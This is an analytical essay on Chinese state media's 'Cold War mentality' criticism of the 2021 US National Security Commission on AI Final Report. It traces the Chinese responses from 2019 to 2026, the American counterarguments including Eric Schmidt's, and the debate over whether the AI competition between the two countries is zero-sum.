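# The "Cold War Mentality" Charge by Chinese State Media Against the 2021 US AI Commission Report

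## The US AI commission and what its report said about China

Congress set up the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 as a temporary advisory body. Its Final Report, delivered to Congress and the President in March 2021, urged the United States to win a competition with China over AI. Chinese state media objected that the United States was reviving containment, its earlier policy of trying to stop Soviet power from growing, and that it saw AI as a contest one country could win only at another's expense. The usual shorthand for this complaint is "Cold War mentality", which is not quoted here from a particular article on the Final Report. The dispute bears on whether talk of an AI race helps to bring one about, a wider question in AI policy.

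### The commission

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence through Section 1051 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. According to the *Preface* to the commission's Final Report, Congress asked it to recommend how to develop AI to meet US security and defense needs, and to study national competitiveness, ways to keep a technological advantage, trends in international cooperation, the risks of military use, and ethics.

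The commission's list of members shows that leaders of congressional committees, from both parties, nominated 12 of the 15 members, and the secretaries of defense and commerce nominated the other three. Eric Schmidt, who had run Google from 2001 to 2011, was chair, and Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, was vice chair. The commission's *Commissioner Bios* also list four serving executives of large technology companies: Andrew Jassy, head of Amazon Web Services; Andrew Moore, head of AI at Google Cloud; Eric Horvitz, chief scientific officer of Microsoft; and Safra Catz, chief executive of Oracle. Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021) pointed out that their presence raised the question of whose values the recommendations represented. Horvitz answered that the commission had consulted academics and civil society groups,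 and that he had abstained from work on recommendations about the government's relations with the private sector.

The commission's members approved the Final Report by consensus on 1 March 2021. The Black Vault's copy, *Final Report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), runs to 756 pages. The report has 16 chapters in two parts, one on defense and one on "winning the technology competition". The commission had published an initial report in July 2019 and interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020, so Chinese commentators had material to react to well before 2021.

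### The Chinese newspapers and their vocabulary

The two newspapers that matter most in what follows are Global Times and China Daily. Global Times is a tabloid founded in 1993 under the People's Daily, the official newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party. Hu Xijin edited it from 2005 until December 2021. Under him, it became known for often inflammatory commentary on world affairs, according to Lingua Sinica, a reference site on Chinese-language media. China Daily, founded in 1981, is the country's most widely circulated English-language newspaper, and the Party's Central Propaganda Department owns and oversees it, according to State Media Monitor's *China Daily* (2025). A newer version of State Media Monitor's *China Daily* adds that the paper's president holds vice-ministerial rank and that the Party fills the post through its central personnel system. The people who publish both papers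 answer to the Party, though an editorial in either is not a government statement.

"Cold War mentality" (冷战思维) is a stock phrase of Chinese diplomacy. Officials use it to describe the habit of treating another country as an enemy that ideological blocs must contain. In a typical example from the bilingual vocabulary item *Buzzword: Cold War mentality 冷战思维* (2020), Foreign Ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin told the United States to discard its Cold War mentality, "zero-sum game mindset" and ideological prejudice. His remarks followed an article on the Pentagon's website in which Defense Secretary Mark Esper named China and Russia as the United States' top strategic competitors, with China the bigger problem.

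"Zero-sum" is a term from game theory for a game in which the players' gains and losses add up to zero, so whatever one side wins the other must lose. Two countries that claim the same island are close to that position, but two countries that face the same epidemic can both benefit from a vaccine developed in either one.

Asia Times has noted that Chinese diplomats and state media apply the phrase "Cold War mentality" widely, including to US conduct in the South China Sea, trade, and criticism of the Belt and Road Initiative. Outside observers describe its purpose differently. A 2020 essay in Responsible Statecraft, a US magazine critical of American military policy, argued that the phrase serves mainly to criticize threatening and zero-sum behavior by the United States and its allies, and to build support for Chinese policies at home. It also warned against silencing criticism of US policy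 merely because the Party makes the same criticism. A 2018 commentary in Hong Kong Free Press argued that the "cold warrior" label has often been a slur against people who challenge the Party's legitimacy, including human rights campaigners. Both views can be right, since a phrase routinely used to dismiss critics can still describe a particular policy accurately, so the charge against the commission has to be checked against the text of its report.

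### Competing with China

The Final Report states its competitive aim most plainly near the front, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, where Schmidt and Work wrote that "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China". They called China a peer of the United States in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications, and they took seriously its ambition to move ahead within a decade.

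The commissioners said that China could overtake the United States in AI, but they put this more strongly in some places than in others. In the executive summary of the *Final Report*, they wrote that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to become the world's AI leader in the next decade if current trends did not change. In chapter 9, *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, they gave China "a reasonable chance" of taking first place in AI innovation within about ten years, and noted that the main indexes of AI progress still put the United States ahead. They did not predict in either passage that China would win. On the day of the vote, Defense One reported, Schmidt said that the United States was ahead and China was catching up.

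In the executive summary, the commissioners described a race to research, develop and deploy AI, but wrote that the race for AI supremacy was unlike the space race to the moon because AI is not a single breakthrough. In their conclusion, they argued for urgency because advances in AI build on one another and give large advantages to whoever moves first. If so, a country that falls behind may find it hard to catch up. Some passages also drew on Cold War history. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* highlighted one that compared how AI extends adversaries' reach into the United States with how the missile age brought threats closer to home.

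Schmidt and Work described the AI competition as "also a values competition" and called China's domestic use of AI for surveillance and repression a chilling precedent. In Chapter 9, the commissioners listed the strengths of Chinese AI, including respected research papers and large investments in new companies. They wrote that none of these would worry them on security grounds if China were not led by a single-party authoritarian regime that threatens American interests.

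In chapter 15, *A Favorable International Technology Order*, the commission proposed a coalition of democracies. It asked the State Department to lead work on this Emerging Technology Coalition of "like-minded" countries. Members would coordinate technical standards, joint research, export controls and investment screening, and would offer other countries alternatives to digital infrastructure made in China. The commission also said that authoritarian states threaten the cohesion of democratic allies "as an influential bloc of states" able to shape global technology norms.

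The commission's most concrete recommendations were on chips. The commissioners wrote that the United States should stay at least two generations ahead of China in state-of-the-art microelectronics. A generation is roughly one step in the industry's progress toward smaller and faster circuits. The commissioners were partly motivated by US dependence on foreign chips. The United States no longer made the most advanced chips, and Schmidt and Work pointed out that a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, produced the vast majority of them. They suggested perhaps $35 billion in federal investment and incentives to revive domestic production.

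The commissioners wanted subsidies at home to help the United States move faster, but they also wanted to slow China down. In chapter 14, *Technology Protection*, they wrote that export controls should keep sensitive equipment from strategic competitors and "slow competitors' efforts to develop indigenous industries" in sensitive technologies with defense applications. They proposed that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan align their licensing rules so that each would normally refuse to export high-end lithography machines to China. These machines use light to print circuits onto silicon, and no one can make advanced chips without them. The commissioners also warned that controls that went too far could stifle innovation and harm US competitiveness.

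### Working with China

Schmidt and Work wrote in their letter, immediately before the sentence about winning, that the United States should "race together with partners" on ambitious projects that benefit humanity, such as discovering vaccines. They did not say whether China could be a partner. Elsewhere in the letter, "partners" usually appears beside "allies" or refers to industry and universities.

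In Chapter 9, which deals with China by name, the commissioners wrote that the United States can compete "without ending collaborative AI research and severing all technology commerce". They reasoned that supply chains, research partnerships and business ties link the two countries closely, that many of these ties benefit both sides and advance the field, and that cutting them abruptly could be costly for Americans. They therefore recommended "targeted disentanglement", which means cutting ties only in selected sectors, to make US technology supply more resilient, reduce illicit technology transfer and protect sectors critical to national security. They stopped short of full decoupling, which would sever trade, research and investment links between the two economies. Jodi Xu Klein, reporting for the South China Morning Post at the time, also read the recommendation as a call to compete head-on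 without decoupling completely.

The commission argued that the US could counter the Chinese government's efforts to acquire its technology without cutting most ties between American and Chinese researchers. Its reasons mostly concerned US interests. Collaboration keeps US scientists in touch with leading work in China, and 85 to 90 percent of Chinese doctoral students at US universities stay in the country after graduating. In the same chapter, the commission proposed special visa reviews for advanced students and researchers with ties to institutions linked to foreign militaries or intelligence services.

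The main cooperative proposal is a regular, high-level US-China Comprehensive Science and Technology Dialogue, which would cover AI, biotechnology and other technologies that both sides agreed on. The commission gave it two objectives:

- to find specific areas where the two countries could use emerging technologies together against global problems such as climate change, public health threats and natural disasters;
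- to provide a forum for airing concerns about particular uses of these technologies, while building relationships and working procedures between the two governments.

The blueprint for the commission's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* sets out the detailed plan for the dialogue with China. The State Department would lead, in close coordination with the White House science office, and US agencies would each take a topic, such as health care for the National Institutes of Health. The two countries would exchange personnel and share data for agreed research projects, with reciprocal access. The commissioners' conditions were that the dialogue should stay faithful to US allies, form part of a strategy that mobilizes democratic partners, and press China to follow international rules. The United States was to cooperate "from a position of strength", supported by investing at home,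 protecting critical technologies and working more closely with allies.

The executive summary mentions neither this dialogue nor targeted disentanglement. Both are also missing from *Joint Written Testimony* (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021), which four commissioners gave to two House subcommittees on 12 March 2021. The commissioners kept the goal of a two-generation lead in chips and the call to organize to win, and acknowledged only that "deep academic and commercial interconnections" complicate a competitive response. They did keep the proposals for talks with rivals about the military dangers of AI.

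### Autonomous weapons, nuclear launch and military talks

Those proposals come from chapter 4, on weapons that can select or attack targets with some independence from human operators. The commissioners opposed a global ban, and *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* gives three reasons. Governments had discussed such weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. No one could verify compliance, because inspectors would need to see the code inside other countries' weapons. And Russia or China would probably not keep their promises, so a treaty would mostly restrain states that obey international law. The commissioners did not rule out later limits on specific types of weapon if verification became possible, and they recommended research on how to verify compliance.

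They judged that such weapons can comply with the laws of war if they are well designed and tested and a human commander or operator authorizes their use. They considered human approval of every later step in an attack neither realistic nor desirable. They trusted the Pentagon's existing procedures to meet this standard and found little evidence that US competitors had equally rigorous ones.

The commission wanted a firmer rule for nuclear weapons. According to the official summary of its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the United States should state publicly that only humans may authorize nuclear use, and should press Russia and China to say the same. The commissioners thought such pledges could help even though nobody could verify them. They compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does worse because it cannot trust the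 other. A government that suspects a rival of automating its launch decisions has more reason to automate its own, and credible assurances weaken that motive. The full chapter adds that if Russia and China both refused, Washington should organize an international pressure campaign to condemn them.

The commissioners also wanted a standing security dialogue with China on military AI, like the one the US already had with Russia. They wrote that China had for nearly a decade resisted US attempts to set one up, but that Chinese experts had recently participated actively in unofficial talks on the safety of military AI, which might signal interest in official ones. The commissioners wanted to keep the security dialogue separate from the science and technology dialogue so that political disputes would not interrupt discussions about preventing escalation. The two governments could use it to explain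 their military doctrines and to discuss how a conventional conflict might escalate quickly and how unsafe systems might start one by accident.

The commissioners suggested that the United States, Russia and China might eventually negotiate an "international autonomous incidents agreement" setting rules for autonomous military systems. It would be modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which Washington and Moscow signed to keep encounters between their navies from escalating. The commissioners also raised the possibility of sharing with Russia and China technical safeguards against the unauthorized use of autonomous weapons. As a precedent, they cited the Cold War, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the technology for locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without permission.

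## What Chinese state media said about the commission

Chinese newspapers began writing about the commission more than a year before its Final Report. The "Cold War mentality" charge fits their early complaints, and their later ones about US policy in general, better than it fits anything they are known to have published about the report when it came out.

### Reactions to the interim report in 2019

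The commission published an interim report on 4 November 2019 and held a conference the next day. On 8 November, Global Times responded to the conference with an English-language commentary headlined "Zero-sum mind-set won't inspire US AI development". The paper accused Washington of turning competition into confrontation by enlisting "like-minded" allies, a term the commission used in 2021 for members of its proposed coalition of democracies. The commentary also cited Schmidt, the commission's chair, with approval.

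Schmidt was useful to the paper because he opposed cutting research ties. Two days earlier, its Chinese-language edition had carried a news report by Chen Yang (2019), *美人工智能安全委员会主席:勿中断与中国AI合作* ("Chair of US AI security commission: don't cut off AI cooperation with China"). Drawing on Western news coverage, Chen reported that Schmidt thought a ban on working with Chinese AI researchers would damage American innovation, and that separating the two countries' talent would hurt the United States. Chen also quoted an AI researcher in Hong Kong who thought US visa limits on Chinese students and scientists did far more harm to research than the trade war.

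CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, studied how Chinese media received the interim report, along with two other American moves that autumn. Its researchers ran Chinese-language keyword searches on Google, Baidu and the messaging app WeChat between 14 November 2019 and 27 January 2020. They saw no official Communist Party outlet editorializing on the interim report. The comment they found came from commercial media:

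- Forward Business Intelligence, a private research company in Shenzhen, mocked US officials at the conference for being nervous about a Chinese kindergarten textbook on AI. It conceded, though, that American fears about AI were "not entirely unjustified".
- TMTPost, a technology news site, published a long interview with Schmidt and Work. The interviewer claimed that the Chinese government would invest $150 billion in AI by 2030. The site contrasted this with the US federal budget for civilian AI research, which it put at under $1 billion for 2020.
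- Duowei News, which writes for Chinese readers abroad, argued that the White House was "overreacting" to industrial espionage. It thought that restricting American companies' business with China was the greater risk to US national security.

These outlets mostly used the commission's work as proof that Americans were worried about China's progress, and warned that disengagement would backfire on the United States. The harsher language in the CSET study was about a different document, the ethical principles for military AI that a Pentagon advisory board had just published. In The Beijing News, Li Zheng, from a think tank associated with China's main intelligence agency, wrote that the United States had "entirely abandoned" the principle of keeping AI out of warfare.

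The Global Times commentary is consistent with CSET's finding, because it was about the conference and appeared in English. But it shows that a search limited to Chinese-language pages could miss what state media told foreign readers, the natural audience for a complaint about American thinking.

### The months before the Final Report

On 20 January 2021, Guangming Daily, a national Party newspaper, published a fuller argument against zero-sum thinking. It was a shortened version of *Global Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence is not a Zero-Sum Game* by Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In the full English text, Zeng wrote that some countries fear losing their lead or "mistakenly assume that the development of AI is a zero-sum game". He thought that exchanges between researchers and companies were suffering as a result, and that there were attempts to isolate some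 countries. He did not name the commission or the United States in that passage.

Zeng argued that AI research gains from exchange. When developers publish their code, people around the world can find and fix its flaws, and open-source communities had driven the spread of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. Countries can also learn from each other's mistakes. Some Chinese schools and universities had tried software that reads students' facial expressions in class, and suspended it after objections about privacy. According to Zeng, schools in the United States and Europe repeated the experiment within months because few people there had noticed the Chinese trials. He accepted that countries compete over models and algorithms, but said that sharing results was still the fastest way to innovate.

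On 24 February, five days before the commission voted on its report, Global Times accused the US of trying to contain China in an article headlined *US Should Make Competition Fair, Not a Game To Contain China* (2021).

### The China Daily editorial

China Daily's editorial *Washington should not continuously get carried away by its red mist* (2021) is the only state-media text known to have discussed the Final Report in the first half of March. It responded to one recommendation, that American universities take steps to stop the Chinese military from stealing sensitive technology, and called it the latest attempt by "China hawks" to obstruct US-China relations, which had begun to improve under President Biden. China had proposed resuming the dialogues that the Trump administration had frozen, and according to the editorial, the commission was working against this. The editorial also treated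 the timing as deliberate, because the United States was then prosecuting at least five Chinese researchers for allegedly hiding military ties on their visa applications.

The editorial aimed its two strongest phrases, "witch hunt" and "China containment strategy", first at the Trump administration and second at the commission. "Witch hunt" referred to the US government's practice of declaring dozens of Chinese companies, institutes and universities to be threats to national security. The editorial attributed the "China containment strategy" to the Trump administration and accused the commission of trying to get lawmakers to "take up the baton". It acknowledged that the report was "far from a policy".

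The editorial does not mention AI except in the commission's name. It omits the goal of staying two generations ahead of China in chips, the controls on chipmaking machines and the coalition of democracies, any of which would have supported an accusation of containment better than the advice to universities. It also omits the commission's proposal for a regular science and technology dialogue with China, which was close to what the editorial calls for.

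The editorial's main evidence that Americans disagreed with the commission was an online Lantern Festival party hosted by the Chinese consulate in Chicago. The presidents of ten US universities had sent good wishes to Chinese students and scholars and praised their contribution to research. Politeness at a consulate's party is weak evidence of what those presidents thought of research security. The editorial ends by turning the accusation of theft against American politicians, who it says were trying to "steal the academic freedom of the US" and endangering the foundation of the country's competence.

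The online version is timestamped 20:26 on 1 March 2021. If that is Beijing time, it was 7:26 a.m. in Washington on the same Monday that, according to Fox Business' *Former Google CEO*, the commissioners approved the report. The hour of the vote is not known, but it was probably later. The newspaper did not need to wait for the vote, since NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) dates from January. Others also commented in advance. Klare (2021), for example, wrote *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* for the Arms Control Association while the commission was still "poised to deliver" its report. The editorial may have relied on the draft or on early press coverage, which might explain why it discussed only one recommendation. China Daily ran the same text again with the date 2 March.

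### The missing phrase

No known article published from 1 to 15 March 2021 by Global Times, China Daily, Xinhua, People's Daily or the broadcaster CGTN applied the phrase "Cold War mentality" to the Final Report, though one may exist in Chinese-language coverage, which is harder to search.

Chinese officials used the phrase, and others like it, during those two weeks, but about other matters. The foreign ministry held ten regular press briefings in the period, and nobody mentioned the commission at any of them, even on 2 March, the day after the vote. Global Times reporters asked questions at six of the ten. On 4 March, spokesperson Wang Wenbin told the United States to give up its "obsolete zero-sum thinking" after a reporter asked about a speech by Secretary of State Antony Blinken (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference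 on March 4, 2021*, 2021). His colleague Zhao Lijian repeated the expression at the 8 March briefing.

Zhao came closer to the stock phrase on 10 March. Responding to an American admiral's stated fear that China could invade Taiwan within six years, he said the United States should abandon "the Cold War zero-sum mentality", according to the ministry's transcript. At the 15 March briefing he used "Cold-War mentality" twice, once about the Quad (the United States, Japan, India and Australia) and once about an article critical of China by Blinken and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. The phrase was in such regular use that later writers could easily have assumed it was also China's response to the AI report.

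At least one Chinese outlet covered the report as news rather than as an affront. *In Beijing and Washington, Leaders Signal a Growing Tech Arms Race* (2021), from the business publication Caixin Global, quoted the commission's warning that China could overtake the United States within a decade.

The nearest match came two months later, on 14 May, when Xinhua's *Emerging AI Cold War destabilizing* (2021) summarized an opinion article in the British journal Nature. According to Xinhua, the article argued that the commission had "resurrected disastrous ideas from the Cold War" and framed its report around winning a competition for AI-enabled warfare. Xinhua added no opinion of its own. The argument it relayed was about the danger of militarizing AI and, unlike China Daily's, did not accuse the commission of trying to contain China. Western critics were already making similar points. In March,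 Garcia's *Artificial Intelligence Wars* (2021), an essay for the Toda Peace Institute, had argued that the commission used its platform to "broadcast an outdated story line".

### The charge as an argument

No single text from 2019 to 2021 sets out the whole charge. Put together from several of them, it has four premises:

1. **The report treats China's gain in AI as America's loss.** Global Times made this complaint about American thinking in its 2019 headline, and Zeng made it about unnamed countries in January 2021.
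2. **The report sorts countries into ideological blocs.** The support is the 2019 Global Times commentary, with its objection to "like-minded" allies. Wang's remark on 4 March 2021 about "ideology-driven cliques" expresses the same idea, but he was answering the question about Blinken's speech.
3. **The report's aim is to hold China back, not to compete with it.** This is China Daily's accusation, and the only one of the four that a state outlet is known to have made squarely against the Final Report when it appeared.
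4. **AI advances through exchange, so this approach harms everyone, including the United States.** Zeng argued this at length. The commercial outlets in the CSET study, Chen's news report and the end of the China Daily editorial all contain the narrower claim that restrictions hurt the United States.

Premises 1 to 3 are about what the commission believed and wanted, so readers can check them against its report. Premise 4 is about how AI develops, and the criticism depends on it. If one country's progress in AI did come at the other's expense, the commission would be realistic to plan on that basis.

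The accusation about holding China back is partly right, since the commission wanted export controls to slow US competitors. But it also wanted to subsidize American chipmaking, which is ordinary competition, so the contrast between containing China and competing with it is too sharp.

Premise 4 is much more convincing for sharing research than for selling equipment. Zeng's examples were computer code, research results and lessons from failed experiments, which a country still has after sharing them. Few companies can build a machine for making advanced chips, so the buyer gains a capability it could not easily get elsewhere. The argument from exchange is therefore a strong objection to shutting out students or ending joint research, but a weak one to restricting equipment. The commission had accepted much of the argument as it applied to research, and advised against ending collaboration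 with China.

### Later versions of the charge

Chinese officials and newspapers kept using all four premises, though usually to criticize US policy as a whole and without mentioning the commission. In March 2024, Foreign Minister Wang Yi objected to a "small yard with high fence" in AI, the Biden administration's phrase for strict controls on a limited set of technologies. He called it a new historic mistake that would hold back technological development in various countries, according to China Daily's *Wang Yi warns against creating AI barriers*.

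The objection to blocs came up again in February 2025, after US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that authoritarian governments were using AI to control their citizens. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that China opposed "drawing lines along ideological difference" and stretching the concept of national security too far, as reported in Global Times' *China opposes drawing lines along ideological differences* (2025).

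The following month Global Times published two pieces on what it called the "China AI threat" narrative. *US 'China AI threat' narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* summed up Washington's logic as "China must not lead." It argued that whenever China looked likely to overtake the United States in some field, Americans declared it a threat and then tried to suppress it. This is the bluntest form of premise 3. Ding Gang's column, *What is behind the rise of 'China AI threat' narrative*, compared the threat talk to a drama that had had endless sequels since the Cold War.

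The most complete version of the charge appeared in a People's Daily commentary in June 2026. *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says* (Tian, 2026) described it in the South China Morning Post. The commentary accused "some people" in the United States of a "zero-sum mentality" and warned against an "AI Iron Curtain" that would divide the technology into rival spheres of influence. It objected to investment restrictions, chip export controls and limits on cloud computing, and argued that China and the United States should develop and govern AI together because they share broad interests. China Daily had also objected to existing restrictions in 2021, when it criticized the Commerce and Defense Departments' blacklists of Chinese organizations, but it blamed those on the Trump administration.

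The commentary was also friendlier than the Iron Curtain image suggests. Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing the month before to set up a government dialogue on AI, and People's Daily called the technology a "new frontier" for cooperation, while accepting that the two countries would keep competing. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning also called AI a new frontier that month. Asked about bloc confrontation in technology at a ministry briefing on 5 June 2026, she said this frontier was for all humanity and should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry".

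Zeng also argued in 2021 that countries need to deal with AI's dangers together, and Chinese experts now make that case more specifically. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from CISS, a research center at Tsinghua University, describes discussions about losing control of AI systems and about AI-enabled cyberattacks. It reports that experts from both countries increasingly recognize that some of these risks are too large for either country to handle alone.

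Li had accused the Pentagon of militarizing AI in 2019, and Xinhua had relayed the complaint in 2021. It falls outside the four premises because a country can militarize AI without trying to contain anyone. It too returned in July 2026, when Science and Technology Daily's *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (2026) accused the United States of speeding up the "militarization" of the most advanced AI. As evidence, it cited a Financial Times report that the US National Security Agency had partnered with the AI company Anthropic to use its Mythos model in offensive cyber missions. It contrasted this with the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China launched in 2023 and which asks all countries to be "prudent and responsible" about military AI.

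## How American commentators answered the charge

No American commentator is known to have named China Daily, Global Times or any other Chinese outlet in a reply to their criticism of the commission. But Americans debated whether the Final Report was a Cold War document, and their debate raised many of the same issues. Schmidt rejected the comparison. Michael Klare, who writes about arms control, thought the comparison was accurate and objected to the report for that reason. The historian Arthur Herman has also described a cold war over AI, but complains that the United States is not fighting it.

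### Competing without a cold war

On 2 March 2021, the day after the vote, Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* quoted Schmidt as saying, "We don't have to have a cold war." He said the United States did need to be competitive. He compared the contest to the rivalries between PCs and Macs and between iPhones and Android phones, which he thought had been good for innovation.

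The comparison with Apple and Microsoft is fair up to a point. They competed for customers for decades while both grew rich, and Microsoft sold Office to Mac users throughout. But the commission wanted the American, Dutch and Japanese governments to stop China from buying chipmaking machines, and neither company could ask those governments to do that to the other.

Schmidt gave a fuller answer about a week later on a podcast from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. Misha Auslin, one of the hosts, asked whether cooperation with China was a zero-sum game that Americans lose because China uses it to build up its own strength. Schmidt replied that many people made what sounded to him like "Cold War pronouncements", and called their view "very unnuanced". He said that the United States was competing with China, and that a country at war would act differently. He said cutting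 off all trade would be "crazy" because it would raise American prices and hurt China as well.

Schmidt expected relations between the two countries to develop like China's relationship with Apple, on whose board he had served. He said Apple would prefer to make its products in a democracy, but no other country could match China's quality and cost. The Chinese government, in his account, would rather be rid of Apple but needs the income, training and technical knowledge. The company and the government argue constantly but keep working together.

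He repeated the argument in September 2021 in *The AI revolution and strategic competition with China*, an essay for Project Syndicate. He wrote that democracies should keep working with China on health care and climate change, and that ending trade was not "a viable path forward". Most of the essay, though, is about winning the competition. In it he repeated the commission's themes of a contest of values and a coalition of democracies, and called on democracies to invest "whatever it takes" to keep the lead.

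His most precise version came the following spring in Daedalus, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. There, Schmidt (2022), in *AI, Great Power Competition & National Security*, set out five parts of a sensible technology relationship with China:

- cutting specific links that create unacceptable vulnerabilities, for instance in technology with clear military uses;
- continuing joint research that brings significant benefits to both sides;
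- continuing trade between the two technology industries;
- collaborating more on shared scientific problems;
- spending more federal money on research, to help the United States win the competition over digital platforms.

Three of the five involve working with China, and the United States never had comparable commercial ties with the Soviet Union. This convincingly answers the accusation that he wanted to cut China off. It is a less convincing answer to the accusation of zero-sum thinking, because the same article repeats the commission's goal of staying at least two chip generations ahead.

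### Gaining together and coming first

Two countries can both benefit from AI while competing for a lead that only one can hold. The invented figures below measure each country's income, and the country with the higher figure leads.

| | United States | China | Combined | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 80 | 180 | United States |
| Future with open exchange | 130 | 140 | 270 | China |
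| Future with restrictions | 115 | 85 | 200 | United States |

The contest is zero-sum in rank, because China can take first place only if the United States loses it, but not in income, because both countries would be richer than they are today whichever one leads. Schmidt could therefore truthfully say that both countries stood to gain, though his critics would also be right that his commission wanted first place, which China could not hold at the same time.

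An American who cares only about income should prefer open exchange, since 130 is more than 115. But suppose being first is worth *w* points to the United States, perhaps because it brings military security. The restricted future is then worth 115 + *w*, which is more than 130 if *w* is greater than 15. Zeng's argument that AI advances through exchange is about the size of everyone's income, not the size of *w*. The conflict also depends on the figures. If open exchange took the United States to 130 and China only to 120, the United States would still be first, and Americans would have no reason to give up the extra income.

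The comparison with PCs and Macs implies that *w* is small, because coming second did Apple little lasting harm. Elsewhere Schmidt has argued that it is large. On the Hoover podcast he said that the country controlling the global platform would get "all the returns", in both security and economics. He explained in Daedalus that a digital platform becomes more attractive as more people use it, so the market supports only a few big ones. Countries come to rely on foreign-run platforms, which a foreign government could threaten to withdraw in a crisis. This is a serious argument for wanting to be first, though it applies better to social networks and online payments than to scientific research, where a discovery in one country is soon useful in another.

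He has made a stronger claim about artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. "It does matter who's first," he told a Harvard audience in 2024, arguing that even a lead of a few months can grow (The Harvard Crimson, 2024). He also suggested there that the United States and China agree not to give AI systems control of military systems or the ability to launch attacks.

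The goal of a two-generation lead in chips is the hardest part of the Final Report to reconcile with Schmidt's denials. It is stricter than wanting to come first because it requires the United States to stay a fixed distance ahead. Suppose American chipmakers are at generation 10 and Chinese ones at generation 8. If the Americans advance by one generation and the Chinese by three, both reach generation 11, and the American goal has failed even though both have better chips than before. "We don't want them to catch up," Schmidt said on the podcast. The United States can keep its distance by speeding up or by slowing China down, and the commission recommended both.

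Defenders can reply that the goal covers only one industry, which has obvious military importance and in which the United States depended on factories close to China. Schmidt also told Axios that hardware exports are much easier to control than algorithms, which spread across borders anyway. That explains why the commission chose chips, but chips that guide weapons can also run a hospital's software, so restrictions hold back civilian work too.

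According to IT之家's *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026) ("Former Google CEO Schmidt criticizes China's open-source AI"), Schmidt told a conference in Washington in May 2026 that he and others in government had worked very hard to keep AI chips out of China, but that the limits were starting to fail because Chinese developers had built top models on weaker hardware. He said he liked the United States having a real competitor but disliked China's promotion of open-source AI, which put the technology largely beyond American control.

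He still talks about the contest in both ways. His December 2025 TIME essay, *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race*, described several overlapping contests, the first between the United States and China. In October 2026 he told a conference in San Francisco that AI competition between the two countries was not zero-sum and that China was not an enemy. China Daily, which had accused his commission of containment in 2021, reported these remarks in *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026) ("Former Google CEO: US-China AI gap only six months, most countries may use Chinese models"), but did not mention the commission.

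Like Schmidt, Gina Raimondo, who oversaw chip export controls as President Biden's commerce secretary, supports both competing and cooperating with China. In *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI* (2026), she argues that the United States should outdo China in AI and work with it on the risks.

### China's conduct as a defense

Two think-tank assessments from March 2021 defended the Final Report without discussing the Cold War comparison. Megan Lamberth and Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) praised the report in *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (Defense One, 2021) as a concrete plan for a country whose lead was shrinking fast. They expected the report's position on autonomous weapons to be its most controversial part.

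Matt Sheehan's *American Leadership on AI Requires a Partisan Cease Fire* (MacroPolo, 2021) is more relevant to containment. Sheehan counted nearly 700 uses of "China" or "Chinese" in the Final Report but argued that its core recommendations were about the United States. They were to reorganize the White House, spend more on research and chip factories, and admit more skilled immigrants, with a green card for anyone who earned a doctorate in science or engineering at an American university. He concluded that America's chief opponent was its own partisan politics.

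Most of the recommendations fit that description, and a government trying to shut China out would be unlikely to offer permanent residence to Chinese scientists. But recruiting them also takes talent away from China, and Sheehan did not discuss the export controls, which were closely connected to policy toward China.

Other Americans defended a competitive policy by pointing to what China was doing, usually citing the national AI plan that its State Council issued in July 2017. The plan set targets for 2020 and 2025 and aimed to make China the world's center of AI innovation by 2030. CNAS (2018) mentioned it before the commission's members had been appointed. At a Pentagon briefing in April 2021, Lieutenant General Michael Groen, who ran the military's AI center, said China's "declared intent is to be globally dominant in AI by 2030", as Seapower (2021) reported. "Dominant" is stronger than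 the plan's own target. On the Hoover podcast, Schmidt said he took China's published ambitions at face value and concluded that China would be the United States' main competitor for decades.

He also pointed to military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of getting companies and universities to share technology with the armed forces. He said the policy meant Americans had to assume that every leading Chinese technology company had some hidden military role. Herman's essay for Commentary magazine, which the Hudson Institute republished, describes the policy at work in joint laboratories, including one for defense technology at Tsinghua University.

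Herman also gives the most detailed account of surveillance in Xinjiang, the western region where the authorities have detained and closely monitored Uyghurs and other Muslims. He describes thousands of police checkpoints, 160,000 cameras in the regional capital, and software that combines facial images with iris scans, blood samples and DNA. One police app that Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered could flag people for having spent time abroad or for using a lot of electricity.

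This evidence answers part of the charge. The word "mentality" suggests that Americans see an enemy out of habit, but the 2017 plan and military-civil fusion gave them reasons unrelated to the Soviet Union. The plan also shows that China wanted first place for itself. Surveillance in Xinjiang is a good reason for democracies not to want Chinese technical standards for facial recognition.

Whether a policy is containment and whether it is justified are separate questions, and China's conduct mainly helps answer the second. The United States contained the Soviet Union, for example, and many Americans think it was right to. Someone who says that China's behavior made export controls necessary defends the controls and so accepts that the United States was trying to hold China back. China's conduct does not show that the commission had no wish to contain China or organize a bloc against it.

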